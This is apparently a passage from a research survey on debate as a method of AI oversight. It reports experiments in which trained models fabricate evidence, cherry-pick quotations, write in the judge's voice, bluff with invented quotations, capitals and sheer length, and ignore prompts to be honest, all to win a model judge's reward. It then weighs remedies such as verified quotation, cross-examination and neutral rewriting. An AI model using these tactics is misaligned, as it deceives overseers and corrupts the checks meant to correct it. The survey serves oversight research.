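Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied ordinary RLHF, which has no opposing debater, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions and another to write programs, and never asked either to mislead. The rewards came from stand-ins for human ratings. For the questions, they used models trained to predict human judgements. For the programs, they checked whether the code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

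People then evaluated answers and programs from before and after training. They had the passage and three minutes for each question, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
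| Programs | Two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed. Each question had only two possible answers, so evaluators who were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time did worse than random guessing.

The question-answering model learned to frame its case by cherry-picking evidence, and it went beyond framing by fabricating evidence. It also gave consistent arguments for false answers and used subtle causal fallacies. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. An opponent could have pointed out the fabricated evidence or supplied a test that the program failed.

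### Training both sides on a hidden story

Earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first that did, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B to argue both sides of QuALITY questions before a judge that could see only the parts of the text that the debaters quoted.

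The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Without further training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, so Arnesen and colleagues first trained it on human verdicts. The debater then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question. For each speech, the researchers ran the debate to its end and recorded r, the judge's final confidence in that side. Training pushed the model to prefer speech 1 over speech 2 with probability

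1 / (1 + e<sup>−γ(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

where γ sets how much a difference in confidence matters. The correct answers played no part in the reward.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who had not seen each other's speeches. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Debate's advantage therefore came more from the judge hearing a case for each answer than from rebuttal. However, further training improved the judge's accuracy only in debate.

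In one published transcript, two copies of the fully trained debater disagree about whether a family in a story is travelling as missionaries or to make money. Each quotes a genuine line, says the story "explicitly" gives the motive it argues for, and accuses the other of misinterpretation in almost identical words. Neither line states why the family is travelling. The debaters could not invent evidence because their quotations were verified, but they could still overstate what it meant. The reward may not have created this habit, because the model had first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4.

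### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported training a much more capable model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution with a final answer, and the critic read it and argued against it. Both could reason privately before writing.

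The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. Working alone, it solved about 66 per cent of the problems. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the same way, a new AI model might become more capable than the older model supervising it.

The judge assessed each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted its final answer, and the critic's was the share that did not. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the answer, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critics also lost reward for exceeding a word limit, which the researchers set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs.

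In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks lead the solver to write correct solutions. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first response.

The researchers compared debate with a solver trained alone on the same judge's verdicts. They also trained a solver directly on the correct answers, to estimate the best result they could expect. The debate runs used correct answers only for measurement.

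### Measuring whether the judge still tracks the truth

A judge can look fairly accurate after it has stopped telling good solutions from bad. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70 per cent of the time. The DeepMind researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

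MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP incorrect ones, and rejects TN incorrect solutions and FN correct ones.

Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the incorrect ones is 87 per cent accurate and has an MCC of 0.69. If the solver then learns to make wrong solutions look convincing, the judge might accept 69 of the correct ones and 27 of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy would fall only to 72 per cent, but its MCC would fall to 0.20. The researchers counted a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

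Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

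Debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45 per cent, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge's rewards and the correct answers. The researchers put more weight on the stability of accuracy during training than on this gain. On a task with no answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and so would not know when to stop training.

The critic may not account for all of the delay in judge hacking. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone could delay judge hacking.

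Showing the judge a rival answer worked less well than adding a critic. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem than when it saw only one. This seems to conflict with Arnesen and colleagues' results for paired consultancies, but they only tested that format and never trained their model to win in it.

### The arguments that training produced

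The solver trained alone learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic. Such remarks appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60 per cent mark. In one transcript about a secretary typing letters from a pile, the solver made an unjustified assumption and then added imagined approval from both the critic and the judge. The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the wrong answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

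Real critics changed which strategies worked. Against the standard judge, the solver stopped impersonating others, although it still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out genuine gaps in the reasoning. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones, but these quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight verdicts.

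The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Critics now relied mostly on bluffs. Some of their tactics involved false claims and others only framing, and the two need different defences.

| Behaviour | Where it appeared | False claim or framing? |
|---|---|---|
| Solver writes as if it were the judge or critic | Solver alone | False claim |
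| Critic invents quotations or wrongly alleges a misreading | Weakened judge | False claim |
| Critic quibbles over the problem's wording | Standard judge | Framing, where the ambiguity is real |
| Critic wins by writing at great length | No word limit | Framing, possibly with false claims |
| Critic uses bold type or emphatic language | Weakened judge, or a 150-word limit | Framing |
| Solver uses capitals and accuses the critic | Weakened judge, with a rebuttal | Framing |

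A judge can catch an invented quotation by checking it against the solution, but bold type and capitals contain no claim to check. Both sides learned to use this kind of emphasis, even though the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language.

Length had the largest effect. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, a 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle mathematical error.

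Persuasion may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. A solver trained on correct answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, while one trained on the judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on new problems as on its training problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while the mathematics differs. If so, a debater that learns an effective slant on a few questions could use it on many others.

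### Why the reward overrode the instruction to be honest

In most debate runs, the critic was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and objected only to errors that changed the answer. These critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when they behaved just like critics prompted to present the strongest case against the solver.

The rewards explain the change. If the critic confirms that a correct solution is correct, all eight verdicts will probably favour the solver, and the critic will earn nothing. If it bluffs and fools the judge on one of the eight verdicts, it earns 0.125. Lying carries no penalty, so even a bluff that usually fails is better for the critic than conceding. Late in training, about three in four solutions were correct, so an honest critic would have had to concede most of its debates.

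Enough training on verdicts can also erase the effect of a debater's prompt. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started low but rose during training to nearly its usual peak, because a correct solution was easier to defend.

To address this, the researchers kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded the same model just for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so well. Its difficulty was in persuading the judge, which may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much.

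### Why a rebuttal helped although the style got worse

With the weakened judge, the researchers let the solver rebut the critic. The solver used capitals, bold type and accusations, but the judge's MCC was still more stable with the rebuttal than without it, and the solver's accuracy came close to its level with the standard judge and a single critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, whose MCC was already stable with a critique alone.

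Without a rebuttal, a critic's invented quotation is the last thing a judge reads, and a judge that writes fewer than 50 words is unlikely to check it. The rebuttal lets the solver deny the quotation and restate the step. Both sides can also use emphatic language, so the emphasis may partly cancel out. The researchers noticed that the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these exchanges, but they cannot fully explain how debate kept the judge reliable.

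One transcript shows how a rebuttal can answer an insinuation. The solver had correctly solved a problem that involved a derivative. The critic asked the judge to look carefully at the derivative and called that step crucial to the argument. It alleged no error and said nothing false, but it implied that something was wrong. The solver restated the derivative, explained why it was correct and called the critique "baseless". The judge accepted the solution.

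That insinuation may have come from the prompt rather than the reward. In one version of the prompt, the critic was told that if it found no error, it should direct the judge to the part of the solution most worth checking.

### Better answers from a misled judge

The DeepMind paper compares its results with a concurrent experiment that had a similar design but a worse outcome for the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver's accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking increased. The experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct and problems from MATH, an easier dataset.

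The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference partly to problem difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the experimenters handicapped it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so its main way to win is to raise spurious objections. The DeepMind problems left more room for both the solver and the critic to improve. The models and training methods also differed, so problem difficulty is only a plausible explanation.

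The two results are closer than they first appear, because DeepMind's own critics came to dominate when they had no word limit. A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose that harsh critiques leave the judge accepting 40 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as an incorrect one, so the solver learns to be correct. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects nearly everything, the two kinds of solution earn about the same reward and the solver has little left to learn from. This may have happened in the runs without word limits.

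This tolerance depends on bluffs hurting correct and incorrect solutions about equally. A slant that made wrong answers easier to defend would push the solver towards them.

### Choosing the best argument instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026). Like Khan and colleagues, the researchers selected the arguments most likely to persuade a judge and left the model itself unchanged. If there are N arguments and the experimenter draws n of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the argument ranked k from the bottom has a probability of selection of

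(k/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((k − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>

With 50 arguments, the top one has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18 per cent chance when n is 10. Raising n separately for the solver and the critic shows which one's skill matters.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques barely improved accuracy over an ordinary critique.

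A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs in the language Lean. On those proofs, it also raised the solver's win rate, so the solver was persuading the judge to accept bad proofs.

These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs with a fixed critic, which did no better than the solver alone. The methods may explain the difference, because selection can only choose among arguments the model already writes, while training over thousands of problems can teach a solver a new trick that a fixed critic cannot learn to answer. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics, and its debaters had no private reasoning in which to look for errors.

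On some programming problems, selection did find better critiques, usually ones with a counterexample. On one problem, the judge gave a wrong program a 59 per cent chance of being correct after reading a weak critique, and no chance after reading a stronger one. The stronger critique considered a random walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row, and asked how many steps it takes on average to visit both ends. The program's formula gives 6. The critic said the correct answer was 4, and Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end, and each later attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but did not catch the mistake in the calculation that persuaded it.

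The judge's instructions matter too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this with best-of-16 selection among 1,920 programs whose correctness was already known from automated tests. It found that changing one word to make a strict instruction lenient caused Llama and Mistral judges to go from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. A debater trained against either judge would get a very different reward for the same work depending on that word.

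### Why mathematics is a favourable test

A competition problem has one correct final answer. The DeepMind judge was told to rule only on that answer and could try to solve the problem itself, so framing had less room to sway it than in almost any other task. The spurious objections failed most often when the judge rechecked the algebra. A judge deciding whether an AI agent took "reasonable care" has no equivalent calculation to check. The DeepMind researchers warn that on subjective questions, a model judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one.

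There is little evidence from other subjects. Arnesen and colleagues' gains came from questions that could be answered from a story, and Guan and Hou found that trained prover-estimator debates failed to produce truthful reasoning about long texts. All of these debate runs also used models' verdicts to reward debaters. People may have different weaknesses from models. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but made some weaker models less accurate. A critic trained against people might stop using capitals and learn a calmer style that is harder to notice.

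The solver and the critic in the DeepMind design were also the same model, so discarding the critic's speeches may not remove the habits it learned. A model that has spent half its training learning to discredit correct solutions might use those skills when it is no longer playing the critic. The researchers left the effects of debate training on deception and persuasion in other settings to future work.

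## Remedies that constrain what debaters may say

Telling debaters to be honest has little lasting effect when training rewards them for winning. Developers can instead restrict what debaters say, when they say it or how it reaches the judge. These rules work better against false claims and shifting meanings than against a debater who selects true facts and interprets them favourably.

### Verified quotation

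In Khan and colleagues' debates, software compared each quotation with the story. It marked exact matches as verified and all others as unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also told the judge that any passage in ordinary quotation marks was unverified.

Telling the judge not to trust unverified quotations blocks invented evidence only if the judge follows the instruction. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed these quotations anyway. Developers could solve that problem by deleting unverified quotations before the judge reads the debate.

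A quote that exactly matches its source can still mislead. If a log entry reads "deleted 312 files, 309 of them in backup", the software would verify the partial quote "deleted 312 files", and the opponent would have to notice the omission and supply the rest.

Opponents often fail to do this. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts that human judges gave in the study's main trial. In 67 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking a passage that would have proved its answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In 26 per cent, quotations could not easily show that the correct answer was right. In 74 per cent of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

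A stricter rule would allow only quotations. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge was most accurate under that rule, but they kept the debaters' prose because people find it more natural to read. Without prose, a debater also couldn't explain how two passages fit together, which matters when no single passage contains the answer.

### Letting the judge check facts

A protocol can let the judge check debaters' claims instead of relying on debaters to quote the source. In an August 2026 experiment, a few checks made judges less accurate.

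The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, so no judge could know the facts beforehand. The 106 questions required debaters to combine several facts and left some room for argument. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state, the Ossene Compact, relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy.

The blockade cut the Compact off from the tin it needed for bronze, so the Compact learned to smelt iron. By the sixth year, it was producing more iron than it ever had bronze, and the Confederacy had lost 60 per cent of its toll revenue. The honest debater argued that the Compact had become self-sufficient. The dishonest debater accepted the production figure but called it misleading because it left out the cost of developing a new technology. This debater described the switch to iron as a desperate response and the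 lost tolls as a temporary setback.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argued each question over three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description of the continent, but it could ask another copy of Llama 3.3 70B whether the text supported a particular assertion. This checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, larger judge | Dishonest wins, smaller judge |
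|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. With the larger judge, the dishonest side won 30 debates when the judge had two checks, compared with six when it had none. The smaller judge's increase with one check is small enough to be due to chance.

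The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. One was a misleading "no" from the checker, which started about 60 per cent of the larger judge's new errors. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention any dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", and the judge lost confidence in a debater whose claim was essentially true.

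In about 80 per cent of its new errors, the smaller judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes" and concluded that the debater's whole case was stronger.

A better checker could prevent many of the misleading answers. The irrelevant facts are a harder problem, because the checker was right about them and the judge misunderstood what they proved. The debaters in this experiment were not trained against the judge. A debater trained on verdicts could learn to fill its speeches with true statements that are likely to be checked but have little to do with the answer.

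With 20 checks, the dishonest side won none of 39 debates, but that would happen about half the time even if its true win rate were 1.9 per cent, the rate with no checks. The result suggests that many checks are safer than a few, but not that they are better than none.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter method, in which a person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. Each check must have a limited chance of passing a false claim, whatever the model has said before, because the model's answers can influence which questions the person asks next. If that chance is never more than 10 per cent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three checks. This limits the influence of persuasive prose, but an irrelevant fact would still pass every time.

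### Cross-examination

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people as the two debaters and the judge. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them.

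Dishonest debaters often won by using ambiguous language. The team illustrated the tactic with prime numbers. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this by claiming that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent disputes the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds reasonable, but the debater has counted 5 twice by changing what "between" means.

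The same thing happened in a puzzle about an iceberg with air trapped inside. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the step being challenged. The honest debater could point out the switch, but often couldn't convince the judge with an explanation of a few hundred characters.

Cross-examination makes the debater commit to one meaning. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it cannot tailor its answer. In the example about primes, the opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second claim is false. If it answers yes, both claims may be true, but they no longer add up to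 five different primes. The opponent can quote the answer to the judge, or question several copies and show that their answers conflict.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. With perfect debaters, it extends debate's reach from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Barnes and Christiano later stressed that this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination does not help an honest debater who cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

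Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the point where the ambiguous term first appeared and replay the debate from there. This relies on debaters not abusing the right to go back. In the other, each debater has a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers in the debater's place, which rewards debaters for leaving their teammates clear notes about what they mean.

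The team thought cross-examination helped, but it developed its rules by looking for failures in its own debates and made no statistical comparisons. Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination in their later human debates, and AISI still lists replicating its benefit with people as an open problem. Holland and colleagues also use the term, but their protocol does not involve questioning a saved copy, and their results are theoretical.

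Cross-examination blocks slant that depends on a word changing its meaning, but it does little against a loaded word whose meaning stays the same. Every copy of a debater could explain that "wiped out" just means "deleted", and the phrase would still sound worse. Cross-examination can also hurt honest debaters if the rules treat every inconsistency as dishonesty, because an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest copies would answer differently.

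### Turn order

The OpenAI team also worried that a dishonest debater who spoke first could break a problem down in the wrong way and then fill in that structure with true statements. The honest debater had trouble rebutting the resulting argument.

Simultaneous turns prevent either side from setting the terms alone. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote each round at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings and then alternating turns. They also hid each speech from the judge until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which side was dishonest. With simultaneous turns, however, a debater must wait a round to answer a new claim.

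The judge still has to read one speech before the other. Khan and colleagues therefore had their model judges assess every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. Some verdicts reversed, and GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98 per cent confident in verdicts that did. A developer using human judges would need a different person for each order, because a person, unlike a model, would remember the first version while reading the second.

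*Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias in model judges, found that swapping helped on ordinary evaluation data but discarded correct verdicts when one answer was clearly better. This can happen when a verdict counts only if both orders agree. Suppose a judge is right 80 per cent of the time in each order and its errors are independent. It will give the right verdict in both orders in 64 per cent of debates and the wrong one in both in 4 per cent. The remaining 32 per cent will have no verdict, although the judge was right in one of the two orders.

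When the two sides have different jobs, swapping their order changes the debate itself. In *MADRAG* (2026), one AI agent argued for an essay's merits and another criticised it before a judge scored it. The scores were better when the advocate went first, and a second round made them much worse. A developer who trains a solver and a critic may therefore have to choose one order and measure its bias.

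### Small questions in neutral words

Another approach, also used in mathematical models of debate, is to break a dispute into questions small enough for the judge to answer directly. Barnes and Christiano's version narrows the debate to one disputed claim each round, and the winner of the final round wins the debate. A debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses which claim to pursue, which stops it from returning to the same question indefinitely. The team also proposed a "question-definer", a person who explains what the original question means without seeing the debate or knowing the answer.

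This structure makes evasion harder and reduces the influence of a compelling overall story, because the judge rules on one narrow point. But a claim separated from its context is often more ambiguous, which is partly why the team needed cross-examination.

The wording of each small question can also affect the answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tests models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, keeping the evidence the same but naming either the correct answer or a wrong one in the question. Models answer inconsistently. Debaters who write the small questions could therefore slant those instead of their speeches. A neutral person or model could write the questions instead, and naming both possible answers in each one might help. Irving's ε-error protocol lets a debater challenge some of the judge's answers, but loaded questions could use up the allowed challenges.

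Answering small questions also doesn't settle how much each answer matters. The two sides in the dispute over the deleted files would give the same answers to questions about the outage, the folder, the engineer and the backup, but the judge would still have to decide whether the agent took reasonable care.

### Rewriting both cases in one style

If wording sways the judge, a protocol could rewrite both cases in the same plain style before the judge reads them. The simplest version removes only formatting. *Judging the Judges* recommends this because four of its five model judges chose text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting in 73 to 97 per cent of comparisons, while people chose it in 57 per cent. Software can strip bold type and capitals without interpreting the text, which would remove some of the emphasis that DeepMind's debaters learned to use.

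Rewriting the sentences requires more judgement. The closest test used consumer complaints, not debates. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) instructed GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini to rewrite complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, while preserving every fact. Each model then chose remedies for its own rewrites, and a third system, Jev, gave a probability for each possible remedy. Priest scored no action as 0, a non-monetary remedy as 1 and money as 2.

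Priest then had GPT-4o mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in one plain, polite and chronological style, and had GPT-4o mini and Jev judge the rewritten versions.

| System and comparison | Gap in average remedy before rewriting | Gap after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, college versus high-school style | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini, high versus low social status | 0.024 | 0.003 |
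| Jev, older versus younger style | 0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, college versus high-school style | 0.008 | −0.007 |

Rewriting nearly eliminated two of GPT-4o mini's gaps but reversed two of Jev's. Both systems remained about as sensitive as before to changes in the facts, such as evidence of a bank error. All the gaps were small, and a rerun on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm GPT-4o mini's improvement.

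Individual decisions did not become clearly more stable. For GPT-4o mini, the average difference between the remedies for two versions of the same complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138, which could be chance. Priest suggests that a standardised version is just another paraphrase, so it can remove a consistent advantage for one style while leaving the judge sensitive to wording.

The rewriter may also alter facts. Two other AI models compared the standardised texts with the originals. In 6.5 per cent of texts, at least one model flagged a change that could affect the remedy, though both flagged the same text in only 0.2 per cent. In a debate, such an error could make a debater lose over a claim it never made. Each side would need a chance to correct the rewritten version, which could start another dispute.

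A debater that rewrote its own case could also put the slant back in, so the developer would have to choose a separate model as the rewriter. The developer would have to test that model with the judge it will serve, because Jev's reversed gaps show that a style that works for one judge can bias another. Giannouris and colleagues' wording score, which compares each sentence with a neutral statement of the same fact, could help with this testing, but someone would still have to decide what counts as neutral.

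Complainants also weren't trying to defeat the rewriter. A debater in training would earn its reward after the rewriting, so it would learn to use whatever slant survived. Priest told the rewriter to preserve every claim at its original strength and certainty, so a debater could still choose favourable facts and overstate what they prove.

### Advisers who try to agree

The rules so far leave each debater with a side to defend. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the assigned sides. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The models then worked together for up to five turns. On each turn, they identified the main source of their disagreement, reconsidered the evidence and either kept their answer or adopted the other one. A weaker model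 read the discussion and chose the final answer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Judge reads independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accept the more accurate model's answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution did much better than debate, but slightly worse than always following the more accurate of the two models. A developer could use the simpler method of following one model only if past results showed which one to trust.

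The benefit also depended on the judge. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges. With the two stronger groups of judges, it trailed debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between two opposing cases, which an agreement hides.

The judge contributed little once the advisers agreed. They agreed on at least 96 per cent of questions, and GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. On roughly a third of the questions, the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap".

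An adviser with no side to defend has less reason to slant its case, but if it is persuasive, it can still mislead its partner. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86 per cent of its recorded moves, and in 36 per cent of all its moves it switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Framing could therefore affect the result before the judge reads anything.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and they did not train the advisers with the protocol. If training rewarded agreement, two models might learn to agree on whatever the judge was likely to accept. Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry about collusion when they considered making debate less adversarial.

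### Two rules applied to the deleted files

The debaters arguing over the coding agent can support all five facts with genuine log entries, so verifying their quotations would do little to reduce the slant. Cross-examination and neutral rewriting would remove more of it.

The debater arguing for prudence wrote that the agent "looked before it acted". A judge might take this to mean that the agent opened and examined the files, but the agreed facts show only that it listed the folder's contents. The opponent can ask a saved copy of the debater which meaning it intended. If the copy says the agent opened the files, the logs don't support that claim. If it says the agent only listed them, the debater can't later rely on the stronger meaning.

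A neutral rewriter could then change the negligence account to this:

> The agent deleted 312 files without contacting the engineer on call. Its instructions allowed it to delete temporary files and did not mention this folder. Three files are lost. They would still exist if the agent had not deleted the folder's contents.

The prudence account might become:

> The shop could not take orders. The agent listed the files in a folder, found that none had changed in fourteen months, and deleted them. Orders resumed four minutes later. The backup held 309 of the 312 files.

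"Wiped out", "gone for good" and "looked before it acted" have disappeared, but the first account still leaves out the outage and the second leaves out the engineer. Each debater can add what the other left out in its next turn, but the two would still disagree about whether the agent's decision or the incomplete backup matters more.

The rewriter could go further and put all five facts in chronological order, as Priest's rewriter did with the complaints. Both accounts would then begin with the outage, which is where the prudence debater wanted to begin.

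## Remedies that change the judge

After both accounts are rewritten neutrally, a judge still has to decide whether the agent's decision or the incomplete backup matters more. Some remedies therefore change the judging without restricting the debaters. A developer can appoint several judges, give them a procedure to follow, train them to discount slant, or repeat the question in different words to see whether the verdict holds.

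### What voting can correct

Condorcet's original jury theorem (1785) assumes that judges err independently and that each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more reliable than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann stress in *Jury Theorems* (2021) that such optimistic results hold only in suitable circumstances.

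For a jury of 101, the chance of a correct majority is

Σ<sub>k = 51 to 101</sub> C(101, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>101 − k</sup>

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 101. If each judge is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time.

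Majority voting can remove almost all of the effect of slant when the evidence is good, but it magnifies the effect when slant leads most judges to the wrong verdict. In the toy model of slant, a one-sided advantage of 0.35 lowered the honest side's share of verdicts from 55 to 46 per cent in a close case. With 101 independent judges, the same slant would cut the chance of a correct majority from 84 per cent to little more than 20. In the clearer case, slant lowered each judge's accuracy from 70 to 62 per cent, and the majority would still be right about 99 per cent of the time.

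These figures also assume that judges make their mistakes independently, which is hard to achieve when everyone reads the same debate. Suppose 55 per cent of debates convince nearly all readers of the right answer and the rest convince nearly all readers of the wrong one. Each judge is still right about 55 per cent of the time, but adding more judges to the jury barely improves its accuracy. This can happen even if the judges never meet, because they are all misled by the same text. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the independence assumption with weaker premises and proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

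### Juries of people

In their October 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting people who had each judged the same debate alone into 72 groups of three and working out how each group would have voted. The share of groups with a correct majority rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the share rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both increases were statistically significant.

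Neither increase measures the effect of voting, because the groups voted both before and after the debate. The individual members' accuracy also rose, by about 13 points. A fairer comparison is with the people in the main experiment who judged a debate alone and were right 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. The majority vote of three such judges, deciding independently, would be right about 61 per cent of the time, close to the groups' 62.5 per cent. Voting seems to have helped by a few points, as the theorem predicts, but with 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points.

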